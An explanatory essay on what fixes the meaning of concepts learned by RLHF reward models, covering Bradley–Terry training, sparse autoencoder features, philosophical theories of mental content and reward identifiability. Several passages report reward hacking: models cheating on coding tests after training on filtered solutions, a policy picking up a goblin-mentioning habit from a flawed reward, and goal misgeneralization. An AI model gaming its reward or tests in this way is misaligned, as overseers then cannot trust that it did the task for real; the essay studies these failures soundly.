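# What Fixes the Meaning of Concepts Learned by Reward Models

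## Reward models and the question of what their concepts mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to track how good the response is. AI developers use reward models because much of what people want from an assistant is hard to write down as a formula, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers collect many such choices, fit the reward model to them, and then train a language model to produce responses that receive high scores. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), began with simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known through the release of ChatGPT, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

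Suppose people tended to choose accurate answers, and the accurate answers were also longer and more confident in tone. A reward model fitted to those choices might track accuracy, length, or confidence, and its record on the data would look much the same in each case. What makes it correct to say that the model's score, or some part of the network's internal activity, represents one of these and not another?

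In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open-source reward models score every token (a word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed starkly, in some cases between models from the same developer, so developers take a risk when they treat reward models with similar training as interchangeable.

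### From a base model to a score

A reward model starts life as a base model, a pretrained language model that predicts the next token of a text. Such a model turns the text, layer by layer, into lists of numbers called hidden vectors, and its output layer converts the last of these into a probability for every possible next token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, removed that output layer and trained the network to give a single number instead. (Their starting model had already had some training on answers written by people, which is common.) The usual replacement is a weighted sum:

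r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h(x, y) is the hidden vector at the end of the response, and u is a list of weights learned in training. The network's computations about the response affect the score only through this sum.

The training signal is anything that shapes the reward model in training. In this case, it was a set of rankings. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt with a label for the preferred one, so a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

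To turn scores into predictions about such labels, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. It is the assumption that the chance of preferring response A to response B is the logistic function σ of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the difference is 2, e^(−2) is about 0.135, and the probability is 1/1.135, or about 0.88. With equal scores it is 0.5. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

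loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

In the example, the loss is about 0.13 if the annotator chose A and 2.13 if the annotator chose B. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning methods, gives the middle case, in which the scores are equal and the loss is log 2, about 0.693, whichever response the annotator chose. The correction to the scores is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. This factor is 0.12 for a pair that the model already orders correctly by 2 points and 0.88 for a pair that it orders wrongly by 2 points.

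The fitted score predicts people's choices only moderately well. In an experiment with five groups of labelers, Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of the choices of labelers in a held-out group. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so there may have been little more to predict. The small reward model in *OR Else* ordered only 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly, but the study still used it as the reward in every later run. A fit this loose is compatible with many different accounts of what the scores track.

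### How the score trains another model

Researchers call the language model in training the policy. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average score minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model π_ref, normally the policy as it stood before this stage, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the output. They also write down the exact solution:

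π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential deserves attention. With β at 0.5, a 2-point advantage in score multiplies a response's relative probability by e⁴, about 55. With β at 0.1 the factor is e²⁰, or roughly 485 million. An error of 2 points that would hardly matter in a ranking exercise can therefore decide what the finished policy writes.

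The same equation leads to a second kind of reward model. Solved for r, it expresses the score through the two models' probabilities plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and this term cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. So a developer can skip the separate reward model and apply the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the implicit reward:

r(x, y) = β · [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

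In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a response has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more probable.

Explicit and implicit reward models can learn different things from the same data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss. The implicit models depended more on the particular tokens in a response, and they usually did worse than the explicit ones when the responses were paraphrased or translated. They did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were far from the training data.

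A third kind of reward model gives its verdict in words. *RRC* (2026) divides current reward models into discriminative ones, which output a number directly, and generative ones, which produce text. In this report, a judge model is a language model that applies written principles or criteria to responses. Lambert reproduces a widely used set of instructions under which the judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore length. The criteria may also come from a constitution, a list of written principles. Some judges write a critique before the verdict. With others, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, developers read the judgment from the probabilities of certain tokens, such as "Yes" when the question is whether the response is good.

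### Features, concepts and interpretations

An attribute is a property of a response that people can describe in words, such as length or politeness. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that researchers treat as one piece of what the model represents. A concept is what a feature, or the score as a whole, stands for, and an interpretation is a claim in words about which concept that is. Interpretations can be wrong, and they can also be underdetermined, meaning that two or more of them fit the same evidence equally well.

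The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Let h be a hidden vector of d numbers. The encoder turns it into a much longer list z of M numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = TopK(W_enc (h − b))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights and b is a learned offset. TopK enforces sparsity by keeping the K largest numbers and setting the others to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z measures how active that feature is. Other designs use the same idea but enforce sparsity differently.

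*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) built such a dictionary into a reward model. The dictionary had 16 times as many features as the hidden vector has numbers (65,536 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3), and at most 192 were active at once. The score was the sum of each feature's activity times a learned weight, so anyone can see how much each feature contributed. To find out what the features stood for, the researchers collected texts that activated them and asked GPT-4o for a description.

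After the autoencoder was trained, GPT-4o labelled feature 58353, which has a small positive weight, "Calculations and programming". Of the three sample texts printed with it, two give a boxed final answer to a technical problem and the third sums up the merits of a piece of code. Both the label and "the closing line of a technical answer" fit these samples, but a reward model that favours tidy endings differs from one that favours sound calculation. Nothing in the autoencoder's training determines which description is right, because its loss measures only how well a few active features rebuild the hidden vector.

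### Reasons, learned concepts and pursued goals

People discussing what a reward model "values" often conflate three things: the annotator's reasons for choosing a response, the concept the reward model learned from those choices, and what the policy pursues after training on the score. These are causally linked, but any one of them can change while the others stay the same.

An annotator may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that the reward model receives only a single label with no breakdown. Asking annotators to explain their choices helps less than one might expect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices, but 200 times the justification page showed the rejected response as if it were the chosen one. In 91% of these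 cases, participants did not object. One praised the substituted text as specific and accurate although it contained factual errors. Some justifications did trace back to the original choice, so the result is better evidence that stated reasons are unreliable than that people had no reasons at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that many annotator responses are not preferences at all. When they filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

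A reward model can also learn a concept that has little or nothing to do with anyone's reasons for preferring a response. In another experiment, Wu trained reward models on data with a growing share of the labels swapped at random. At 50%, the labels carry no information about which response anyone preferred, yet the correlation between score and response length was 0.39, up from 0.16 with clean labels. The models were far from scoring on length alone, but annotators' liking for long answers can't explain the correlation at 50%.

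The third item, the pursued goal, is a fact about the policy, and even a perfect reward model would not determine it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) named the problem in which a trained agent still acts capably in a new environment but appears to optimise something other than the reward it trained on. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that this can happen even with an entirely correct reward signal, whenever the true goal is correlated with something else.

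In one deployed product, the designers' reason for a reward, what the reward tracked, and the habit the policy learned all differed. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company wanted an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT to be playful, and it trained for this with a dedicated reward signal. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal unintentionally tended to score responses mentioning goblins or gremlins above responses to the same problem without them. The policy learned to mention these creatures more often, even without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward had never applied. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI suspects that reusing model-written text as later training data helped the habit spread.

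Even the way a model reaches a good response can affect what training on that response teaches. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which a prompt encouraged a model to cheat on coding tests. The experimenters kept only the solutions that did not cheat and trained on them without the prompt. GPT-4o then cheated more than before. GPT-4.1, which had often cheated before training, cheated less, though still more than after ordinary training. About a third of the reasoning in the training data stated an intention to pass the tests, which probably explains part of the effect. The models learned by imitating selected responses, without a learned reward, so the result bears on RLHF only by analogy.

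### Where agreement on the data runs out

If a policy only wrote responses like those in the training pairs, it would hardly matter which of two interpretations was right. If every response in the pairs makes one correct claim per forty words, a score that counts correct claims and a score that divides the word count by forty agree on every pair, so they give the same probabilities and the same loss. But the scores can disagree if the policy pads its responses, for example by writing 800 words to make the same five correct claims as a 200-word answer. The first score rates these two responses equally, while the second puts the padded one 15 points ahead, which makes the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring it greater than 0.999999.

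Optimisation tends to find such cases because the policy tries out its own responses and training reinforces those that score well, even if they do so for the wrong reason. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the same structure in the policy's own goals, where a proxy goal and the intended goal call for similar behaviour in the training environment but different behaviour elsewhere.

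Even mild optimisation shows the effect. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used reward models trained on corrupted labels to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. Each model's scores for its own picks rose with the number of responses it chose from, even when half of its training labels had been swapped. But a reward model trained on clean labels scored the half-swapped model's picks no higher than random ones. The clean model is only a stand-in for human judgment, so the experiment measures how far one model's scores drift from another's rather than from the truth.

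Developers can limit the damage with the KL penalty, or by collecting fresh comparisons on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues describe this retraining cycle, although most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. New comparisons help only if they include responses on which the rival interpretations differ. In the example, adding a thousand more pairs of responses with one correct claim per forty words would not change either score.

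## What could make one interpretation of a concept correct

Well-chosen comparisons can show that a score follows word count and not correct claims. They don't explain what makes it right to say that a feature means accuracy, or that it is wrong when it is active on a falsehood. Philosophers have long asked the same question about brains: what makes a physical state about one thing and not another? They distinguish the vehicle, the state that represents something, from the content, which is what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies this distinction to neural networks, treating a feature as a vehicle and the concept it stands for as its content.

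Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that most theories of content are based on information, use, or both. In theories based on information, a state represents what it reliably varies with, while in those based on use, its content depends on its effects. Some philosophers instead determine content by what the state was selected for, and others by whichever interpretation best explains the system as a whole. Interpretability researchers already rely on information when they collect the texts that activate a feature, and on use when they alter a feature and observe the output.

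An invented feature, F, illustrates these answers. Of 100 training responses, 45 are both accurate and confident in tone, 45 are neither, 5 are accurate but hesitant, and 5 are confident but wrong. F is active on the 55 responses that are accurate, confident, or both, and adds 2 points to the score of each.

### What the feature varies with

F is active on 55 responses, and 50 of these are accurate. But 50 of them are also confident. A standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another is mutual information:

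I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Knowing whether F is active removes about 0.76 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a response is accurate, and the same amount about whether it is confident. It removes all 0.99 bits of uncertainty about whether the response is accurate, confident, or both. If a state means whatever it varies with most closely, F means "accurate or confident", and its activity on the five confident falsehoods is not an error.

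The disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor named in 1984, is that any error can be reinterpreted as the correct use of a concept with a broader meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a mental state that supposedly means *dog* but is also caused by foxes seen in poor light. We would like to call the fox cases mistakes, but we need a reason why the state doesn't mean *dog or fox*, which would make it right every time.

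One reply is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light. This helps little with F, which was active on confident falsehoods in the training data itself. Under the test Fodor preferred, a state means "dog" if foxes trigger it only because dogs do. Breaking the link with dogs would then break the link with foxes, but not the other way round. For F, the result depends on how the network computes the feature. If F adds up the outputs of two separate detectors, one for accuracy and one for tone, either link could survive without the other, and the test would not pick out accuracy. Critics object that microelectrodes could also trigger a brain state, whether or not dogs do. Researchers can likewise set F to any value by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed way to separate the causes that fix content from the rest.

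A reward model that reads only text can detect accuracy only through textual signs, such as exact dates or a worked calculation. The distality problem is to explain why F would mean accuracy itself rather than those signs. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober ask whether any theory that defines content purely by causes and probabilities can solve both this problem and the disjunction problem, which they call the hard problem. They consider 8 basic theories and 240 hybrids.

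The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts how Fred Dretske, who based a theory of content on information, illustrated the difficulty with ocean bacteria. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria guide them towards magnetic north and so down to the oxygen-free sediment they need. The magnets could indicate either the absence of oxygen or the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske suggested that a creature represents the distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearer signs could be what it represents instead. Barry Loewer replied that learning ends at death, so the list is complete at that point. A reward model's list is likewise complete when its training stops.

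### What the feature does to the score

F adds 2 points whether accuracy or confidence activated it. F therefore counts in a response's favour, but a feature representing either property could have the same effect.

How the network uses F can be more informative if later layers process F before the score is produced. If those layers cancel F's contribution when the prompt asks for a short story, where factual accuracy matters little, that would favour interpreting F as accuracy. If they cancel it when the prompt asks for a tentative answer, confidence is the better interpretation. Chalmers notes that use theories suit abstract concepts better than information theories do, but often leave meaning indeterminate in many ways. The problem is worse for a reward model because its only output is one number per response.

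### What training selected the feature for

In teleological theories, a state's content depends on its function, which is usually defined as what evolution or a similar process, such as learning, selected it for. These theories allow for error because a state can fail to perform its function and still have it. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and a feature might have the function of tracking accuracy even though it sometimes activates on falsehoods.

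On this theory, F's meaning depends on which of the things it responds to lowered the training loss. Pairs that set an accurate, hesitant answer against a confident falsehood can't settle this, because F raises both scores equally. But suppose annotators chose the accurate answer in 90% of pairs where both answers were hesitant and only one was accurate. If the scores differ only by F's 2 points, the average loss on these pairs is 0.33, compared with 0.69 without F. Suppose also that when both answers were wrong and one was confident, annotators chose the confident one half the time. F then raises the average loss on these pairs from 0.69 to 1.13. Training therefore kept F because it responds to accuracy, even though it also responds to confidence. The theory implies that F means accuracy and misfires on confident falsehoods, although "accurate or confident" fits its activity better.

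Which interpretation is correct depends on the labels. If annotators had also chosen the confident falsehood 90% of the time, scoring either response highly would have lowered the loss, and the disjunctive interpretation would again be correct. If every pair had contained one response that was both accurate and confident and one that was neither, the selection history would not distinguish accuracy from confidence.

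Another objection to selection is that it may not distinguish a thing from its look-alikes. If rabbits evolve neurons that make them freeze when a dog appears, evolution could have selected the neurons for detecting dogs or for detecting things that look like dogs. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander answer that dogs explain why the neurons spread, because dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes don't. In preference training, the same reasoning favors the look-alike, apparent accuracy, over accuracy itself. If annotators believe a falsehood and prefer responses that state it, a reward model that agrees with them gets a lower loss. So F survived because it tracked what annotators took to be accurate.

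The developers' intentions can't determine which concept a reward model learned, because those intentions would be the same however training turned out. They may determine what the model's score is supposed to track, since a reward model is an artefact and an artefact's function can depend on the purpose people give it. For example, a column of mercury responds to both temperature and air pressure, and it can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge depending on the function people give it.

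Reward models are also shaped by pretraining, which Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes complicates the question of which process gives a language model's states their function. F might have formed because it helped predict the next word, and preference training might only have given it a positive weight. Some philosophers doubt that history should matter this much. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses Swampman, an imaginary being physically identical to an ordinary person but with no past. If content requires the right history, Swampman's states have no content. Neither would the features of a reward model whose weights came about by accident, even if it gave every response the same score as a trained one. This matters for the theory of content, but it would not affect a policy trained on the scores.

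### What best explains the whole system

In the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis each asked how to interpret a person from scratch. Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour, while Lewis allowed every physical fact about the person and asked which beliefs, desires and meanings would follow. Chalmers suggests a version for AI that starts from a network's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

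Such interpreters need some principle of charity. Davidson assumed that the subject mostly believes truths. Lewis, quoted in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), would also ascribe to the subject errors that we would have made given the same evidence and training. Mistaking a confident falsehood for an accurate answer is such an error, so charity permits F to mean "accuracy".

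The best interpretation of F depends on the rest of the network. If another feature tracks confident tone regardless of accuracy, there is less reason to interpret F as tracking tone too. If another feature tracks accuracy and stays inactive on confident falsehoods, F looks more like a feature for an expert's manner. Both comparisons assume that researchers have divided the network's activity into the right features, which is disputed.

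On all four approaches, politeness is a poor interpretation of F if it neither affects F's activity nor helps explain F's effects or training. If F were inactive on the five confident falsehoods, the approaches would also come close to agreeing that F represents accuracy, apart from the worry about textual signs. They differ over how to treat F's activity on those five responses. It is correct on the correlation approach but can be an error on the selection approach. Its effect on the score is the same in either case, and interpreting the whole system requires looking at other features.

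### Criteria for language models

Harding turned some of these ideas into tests. On her account, a pattern of activity represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. To test for information, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from hidden vectors. To test for use, the researcher alters a vector so that plausible probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. If the system uses the information, its output should then get worse. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher moves a vector towards the property's true value and checks whether the output improves.

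F carries information about accuracy, but the test for use is harder to pass. Switching F off removes information about both accuracy and confidence, so a worse score would not show which one the network was using. The experimenter would need other directions in the hidden vector that separate the two. The experimenter can test for misrepresentation by switching F off for a confident falsehood and checking whether the output improves. But Harding judges improvement by the task's measure of good output, which for a reward model is usually agreement with labels. If annotators believed the falsehood, correcting F makes the output worse by this measure.

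Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the misrepresentation criterion and asks whether a state carries information that the system can exploit, and whether it plays a causal role in robust behaviour related to what it represents. A map of Toronto with only the highways drawn correctly is enough for a driver who stays on highways, so success and failure don't depend on the representation alone. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it doesn't represent ink because it plays no part in ink-related behaviour. F could meet Yetman's conditions for representing accuracy if it helped the model give accurate responses high scores even when the wording and context changed slightly. It might also meet them for representing confidence.

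Herrmann and Levinstein require more, because they want to know when a language model's internal state is like a belief. The state should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across logically related and reworded sentences, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it as a belief. Each requirement is a matter of degree. Accuracy alone is not enough, since "true" and "true and believed by most Westerners" may apply to exactly the same sentences in a test set. In earlier work, they examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model believed a statement. The data included sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones. After they added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60%.

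F does poorly on coherence as a representation of truth. It is inactive on a response that hesitantly names Sydney as Australia's capital, but becomes active if someone rewrites the same false claim in a confident tone. A better feature could do well on coherence and also be uniform across subjects. Its use would be easier to check than a belief's use in a chatbot, at least in the final layer, where the score is a weighted sum. But people normally expect a belief to do much more than add points to a response. Saying that such a feature tracks accuracy requires less than saying that the reward model believes the response.

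### Plus, quus and scepticism about meaning

Saul Kripke, developing ideas he found in Wittgenstein, argued that even the meaning of "plus" is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*:

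x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have done fits quus as well as it fits addition. Kripke's sceptic therefore asks what fact about you makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that matches what you meant, and lets you cite any fact about your mind or past behaviour. Kripke considers several candidates, including an instruction you once learned, a special experience of meaning addition, and the greater simplicity of addition, and finds none that works. An instruction, for example, can itself be interpreted in deviant ways.

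*Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) restates the puzzle as a problem of extrapolation, in which any function that fits the observed examples is a possible continuation. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses the argument against the view of meaning that underlies language model training. A similar concept for reward models is *quaccurate*, which describes a response that is either accurate and at most 1,000 words long, or confident and longer than that. If no training response exceeds 1,000 words, a reward model that tracks quaccuracy fits the labels as well as one that tracks accuracy.

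A natural reply is that you mean addition because you are disposed to answer with the sum, even in cases you haven't met. Kripke raises three objections. First, some numbers are too large for any brain to handle, so people have no disposition to answer with their sum. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19, this view implies that 28 is the correct answer given what he means by "+". Third, what someone means determines which answer they should give, and a disposition only determines which answer they will give.

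The first objection has much less force against a reward model, because its vocabulary is finite, developers cap the length of its input, and its weights determine a score for every permitted text. Researchers can give it responses of 1,001 words and see whether its scores follow accuracy or quaccuracy. The problem of error remains, because if everything that would activate F counts towards its meaning, F can never be active by mistake.

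Kripke rejected the conclusion that nobody means anything as "incredible and self-defeating". In his sceptical solution, there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demands, but we may still say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough and his mistakes aren't bizarre. On the same view, we could fairly say "this feature tracks accuracy" when the feature matches our judgments of accuracy well enough, though no deeper fact would make the statement true.

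Paul Boghossian and others doubt that this position is stable. If the practice of ascribing meaning follows a norm of agreement, there must be some fact about which norm it follows, and the sceptic denies that there are facts of this kind. George Wilson replies that Kripke's argument defeats only one conception of such facts, on which standards of correctness exist before anyone uses the words. Others hold that meaning something is a basic fact that needs no explanation in other terms. This last reply is hard to apply to F, because F is a quantity that researchers pick out in a network, and it's unclear why it should have a basic meaning of its own.

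Scepticism about meaning is a serious position, but it gives no special reason to distrust interpretations of reward models. If the sceptical argument works, it applies equally to the word "accuracy" as used by the people who write the interpretations. The argument doesn't change any score, but it does remove the basis for saying that F errs by its own standard when it is active on a confident falsehood. Developers can still say that F errs by the developers' own standard, which is normally reason enough to retrain the model.

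### Three kinds of rival interpretation

Some rival interpretations differ only in wording. If "accurate" and "free of factual errors" apply to the same responses and describe the same computation, no experiment could favour one of them, and the choice doesn't matter. Teleological theories wouldn't separate them either, since they generally address what a state refers to, not how it represents that thing. Apparent synonyms still need checking. A poem that makes no factual claims is free of factual errors, but few people would call it accurate, and a reward model might score poems in line with only one of the descriptions.

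Other rival interpretations agree on the training pairs but differ on other inputs, like the claim count and the word count in the earlier example, or accuracy and quaccuracy. The training data can't distinguish them. After training, the network's weights fix how it scores a 1,001-word response, but the network may follow neither interpretation.

The remaining rival interpretations agree on every input and differ only about the mechanism inside the network. Yetman gives the example of a look-up table, a stored list of inputs and outputs that could reproduce any finite function a system computes with representations. For F, one network might combine separate detectors for accuracy and tone, while another detects an expert's manner of writing in a single step. If F's activity were identical in both networks on every input, we could not distinguish them by their scores. We would have to intervene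 inside the networks, for example by removing the tone detector from the first while leaving its accuracy detector in place, which is impossible in the second because it has no separate tone detector. Good performance on new inputs makes a pure look-up table implausible, since a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. Yetman treats such tests as suggestive because they don't directly show which mechanism produced the answer.

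## What comparisons settle about the score, even with unlimited data

More labels can settle some questions about a score. For example, labels on very long responses would distinguish accuracy from quaccuracy. Other uncertainty remains no matter how many labels a developer collects. To isolate it, theorists imagine unlimited data, in which annotators judge every pair of responses to every prompt any number of times. Real datasets add further ambiguity, such as when the accurate responses are also always confident.

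### The probabilities behind the labels

Preference labels record how often each response wins. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call this record the conditional preference distribution. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, it is

ω(y over y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)]

where P(x, y, y′) is the share of the data in which y is the chosen response and y′ the rejected one. If y won 300 of its 400 comparisons with y′, ω is 0.75. The definition assumes nothing about how annotators decide. They may weigh the responses carefully, follow a checklist or toss a coin.

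Bradley–Terry training compresses this table of probabilities into one score per response. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over the compared pairs, of

KL(ω, q) = ω log(ω/q) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω)/(1 − q))

where q is the probability that the scores predict. This quantity is zero when q equals ω and grows as the two move apart. With unlimited data, then, the lowest loss belongs to the scores whose predictions come closest to the real proportions, and a pair counts for more if annotators compared it more often.

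Scores can reproduce the annotators' preferences exactly only if the odds multiply. For example, if annotators prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Scores of log 6 for A, log 2 for B and 0 for C then reproduce all three proportions.

Annotators who each have consistent preferences can break this rule as a group. Suppose a third of them care about accuracy and rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst. Another third care about warmth and rank them B, C, A, and the rest care about brevity and rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for the best possible predictor. The equal scores make the responses look equally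 good, although every annotator ranked them in a clear order.

An exact fit doesn't show that a score measures quality, either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit is exact whenever the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources, as when a developer takes the winners from a strong model and the losers from a weak one. The score is then

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

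where p₊ and p₋ are the chances that the two sources produce y. A response that the strong model is four times as likely to write scores log 4, about 1.39. The reason may be that the response is accurate, or that it begins with the strong model's favourite opening. The converse also holds: any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly could have come from two such sources. A perfect fit is therefore compatible with a score that stands for quality and with one that stands for a text's likely origin.

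Pairs that developers make by editing a bad response into a good one violate the independence condition, because the rejected text predicts much of the chosen text. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong violations as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for the data. Inspecting the scores won't reveal the problem. In a simulation with 16 items, they generated choices first from known scores, and then from altered probabilities that no scores could reproduce exactly but that the same known scores fit best. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the known ones in both cases, with typical errors of 0.10 and 0.07. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second.

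A better base model doesn't necessarily help. If a network had identical hidden vectors for B and C, it would have to score them equally, so the annotators' disagreement about them could not affect the ranking. Dong and Poupart (2026) prove in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the avoidable part of the loss splits exactly into loss from blurred distinctions and loss from forcing conflicting comparisons into one score. A richer representation reduces the first but exposes more comparisons that no single score can fit consistently. Training the representation and the score together doesn't guarantee the best balance between the two losses.

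### Different scores, identical labels

Predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no predictions. The amount added can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. If a poem scores 5 and a mathematical proof written for another prompt scores 3, annotators wouldn't necessarily think the poem is better.

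Suppose a feature is equally active on every response to a medical prompt. It adds the same amount to the scores of both responses in each pair, so the labels don't constrain its weight. A large positive weight therefore doesn't show that annotators like medical topics.

The constant is harmless when training a policy, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy by the same factor, which cancels. But it matters if a developer discards every response that scores below 2, whatever the prompt.

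Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this contrast into a general test. They treat a source of data as a function f, which takes the true reward R and returns the data that R would produce. The intended use is another function, g, which takes a reward and returns whatever the developer wants from it, such as the best policy. Even with unlimited data, a learner could settle on any reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R). If there is more than one, the reward is only partially identifiable. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if

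f(R′) = f(R) always implies g(R′) = g(R)

The constant passes this test when g returns the best policy and fails it when g returns the responses above a fixed cut-off.

Comparisons can show how much better one response is than another, but only because annotators are inconsistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators make more mistakes when two rewards are close, so the rate of mistakes shows the size of the gap. If annotators always chose the response with the higher reward, the labels would determine only the order of the rewards. Rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 would produce the same labels as rewards of 0, 1 and 200. The difference matters when a policy can either earn the middle reward for certain or take an even chance of the lowest and the highest. The certain option is better with the smaller rewards (1 against 0.75), while the gamble is better with the larger ones (100 against 1).

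Skalse and colleagues warn that this information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Under the logistic function, choice rates of 88% and 98% correspond to gaps of 2.0 and 3.9, so the larger gap is 1.95 times the smaller. If annotators' errors followed a normal distribution, the ratio would be 1.75. Learning the form of the noise from the same data as the reward does not easily solve this problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a method that selects the simplest joint account of a person's reward and behaviour always has degenerate solutions available.

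For tasks with several steps, comparisons of whole episodes fix the total reward of an episode but not how that total is divided among the steps. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a learner can take 2 points from every step that leads into some intermediate state and add them to the step that leads out of it. The episode totals and the best policy stay the same, but anyone who reads the individual step rewards as judgments of those steps could be badly misled.

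A harmless ambiguity in the reward can become harmful when the policy moves to a new environment. Comparisons don't determine the reward for any step that could not occur in the training environment. Expert demonstrations determine even less, because the expert's choice depends only on each action's average reward over its possible outcomes. If an action leads to each of two outcomes half the time, rewards of 5 and 5 explain the same behaviour as rewards of 0 and 10. If the new environment always produces the second outcome, the action is worth 5 under the first pair of rewards and 10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations can be almost arbitrary wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, as long as rewards may depend on the outcome.

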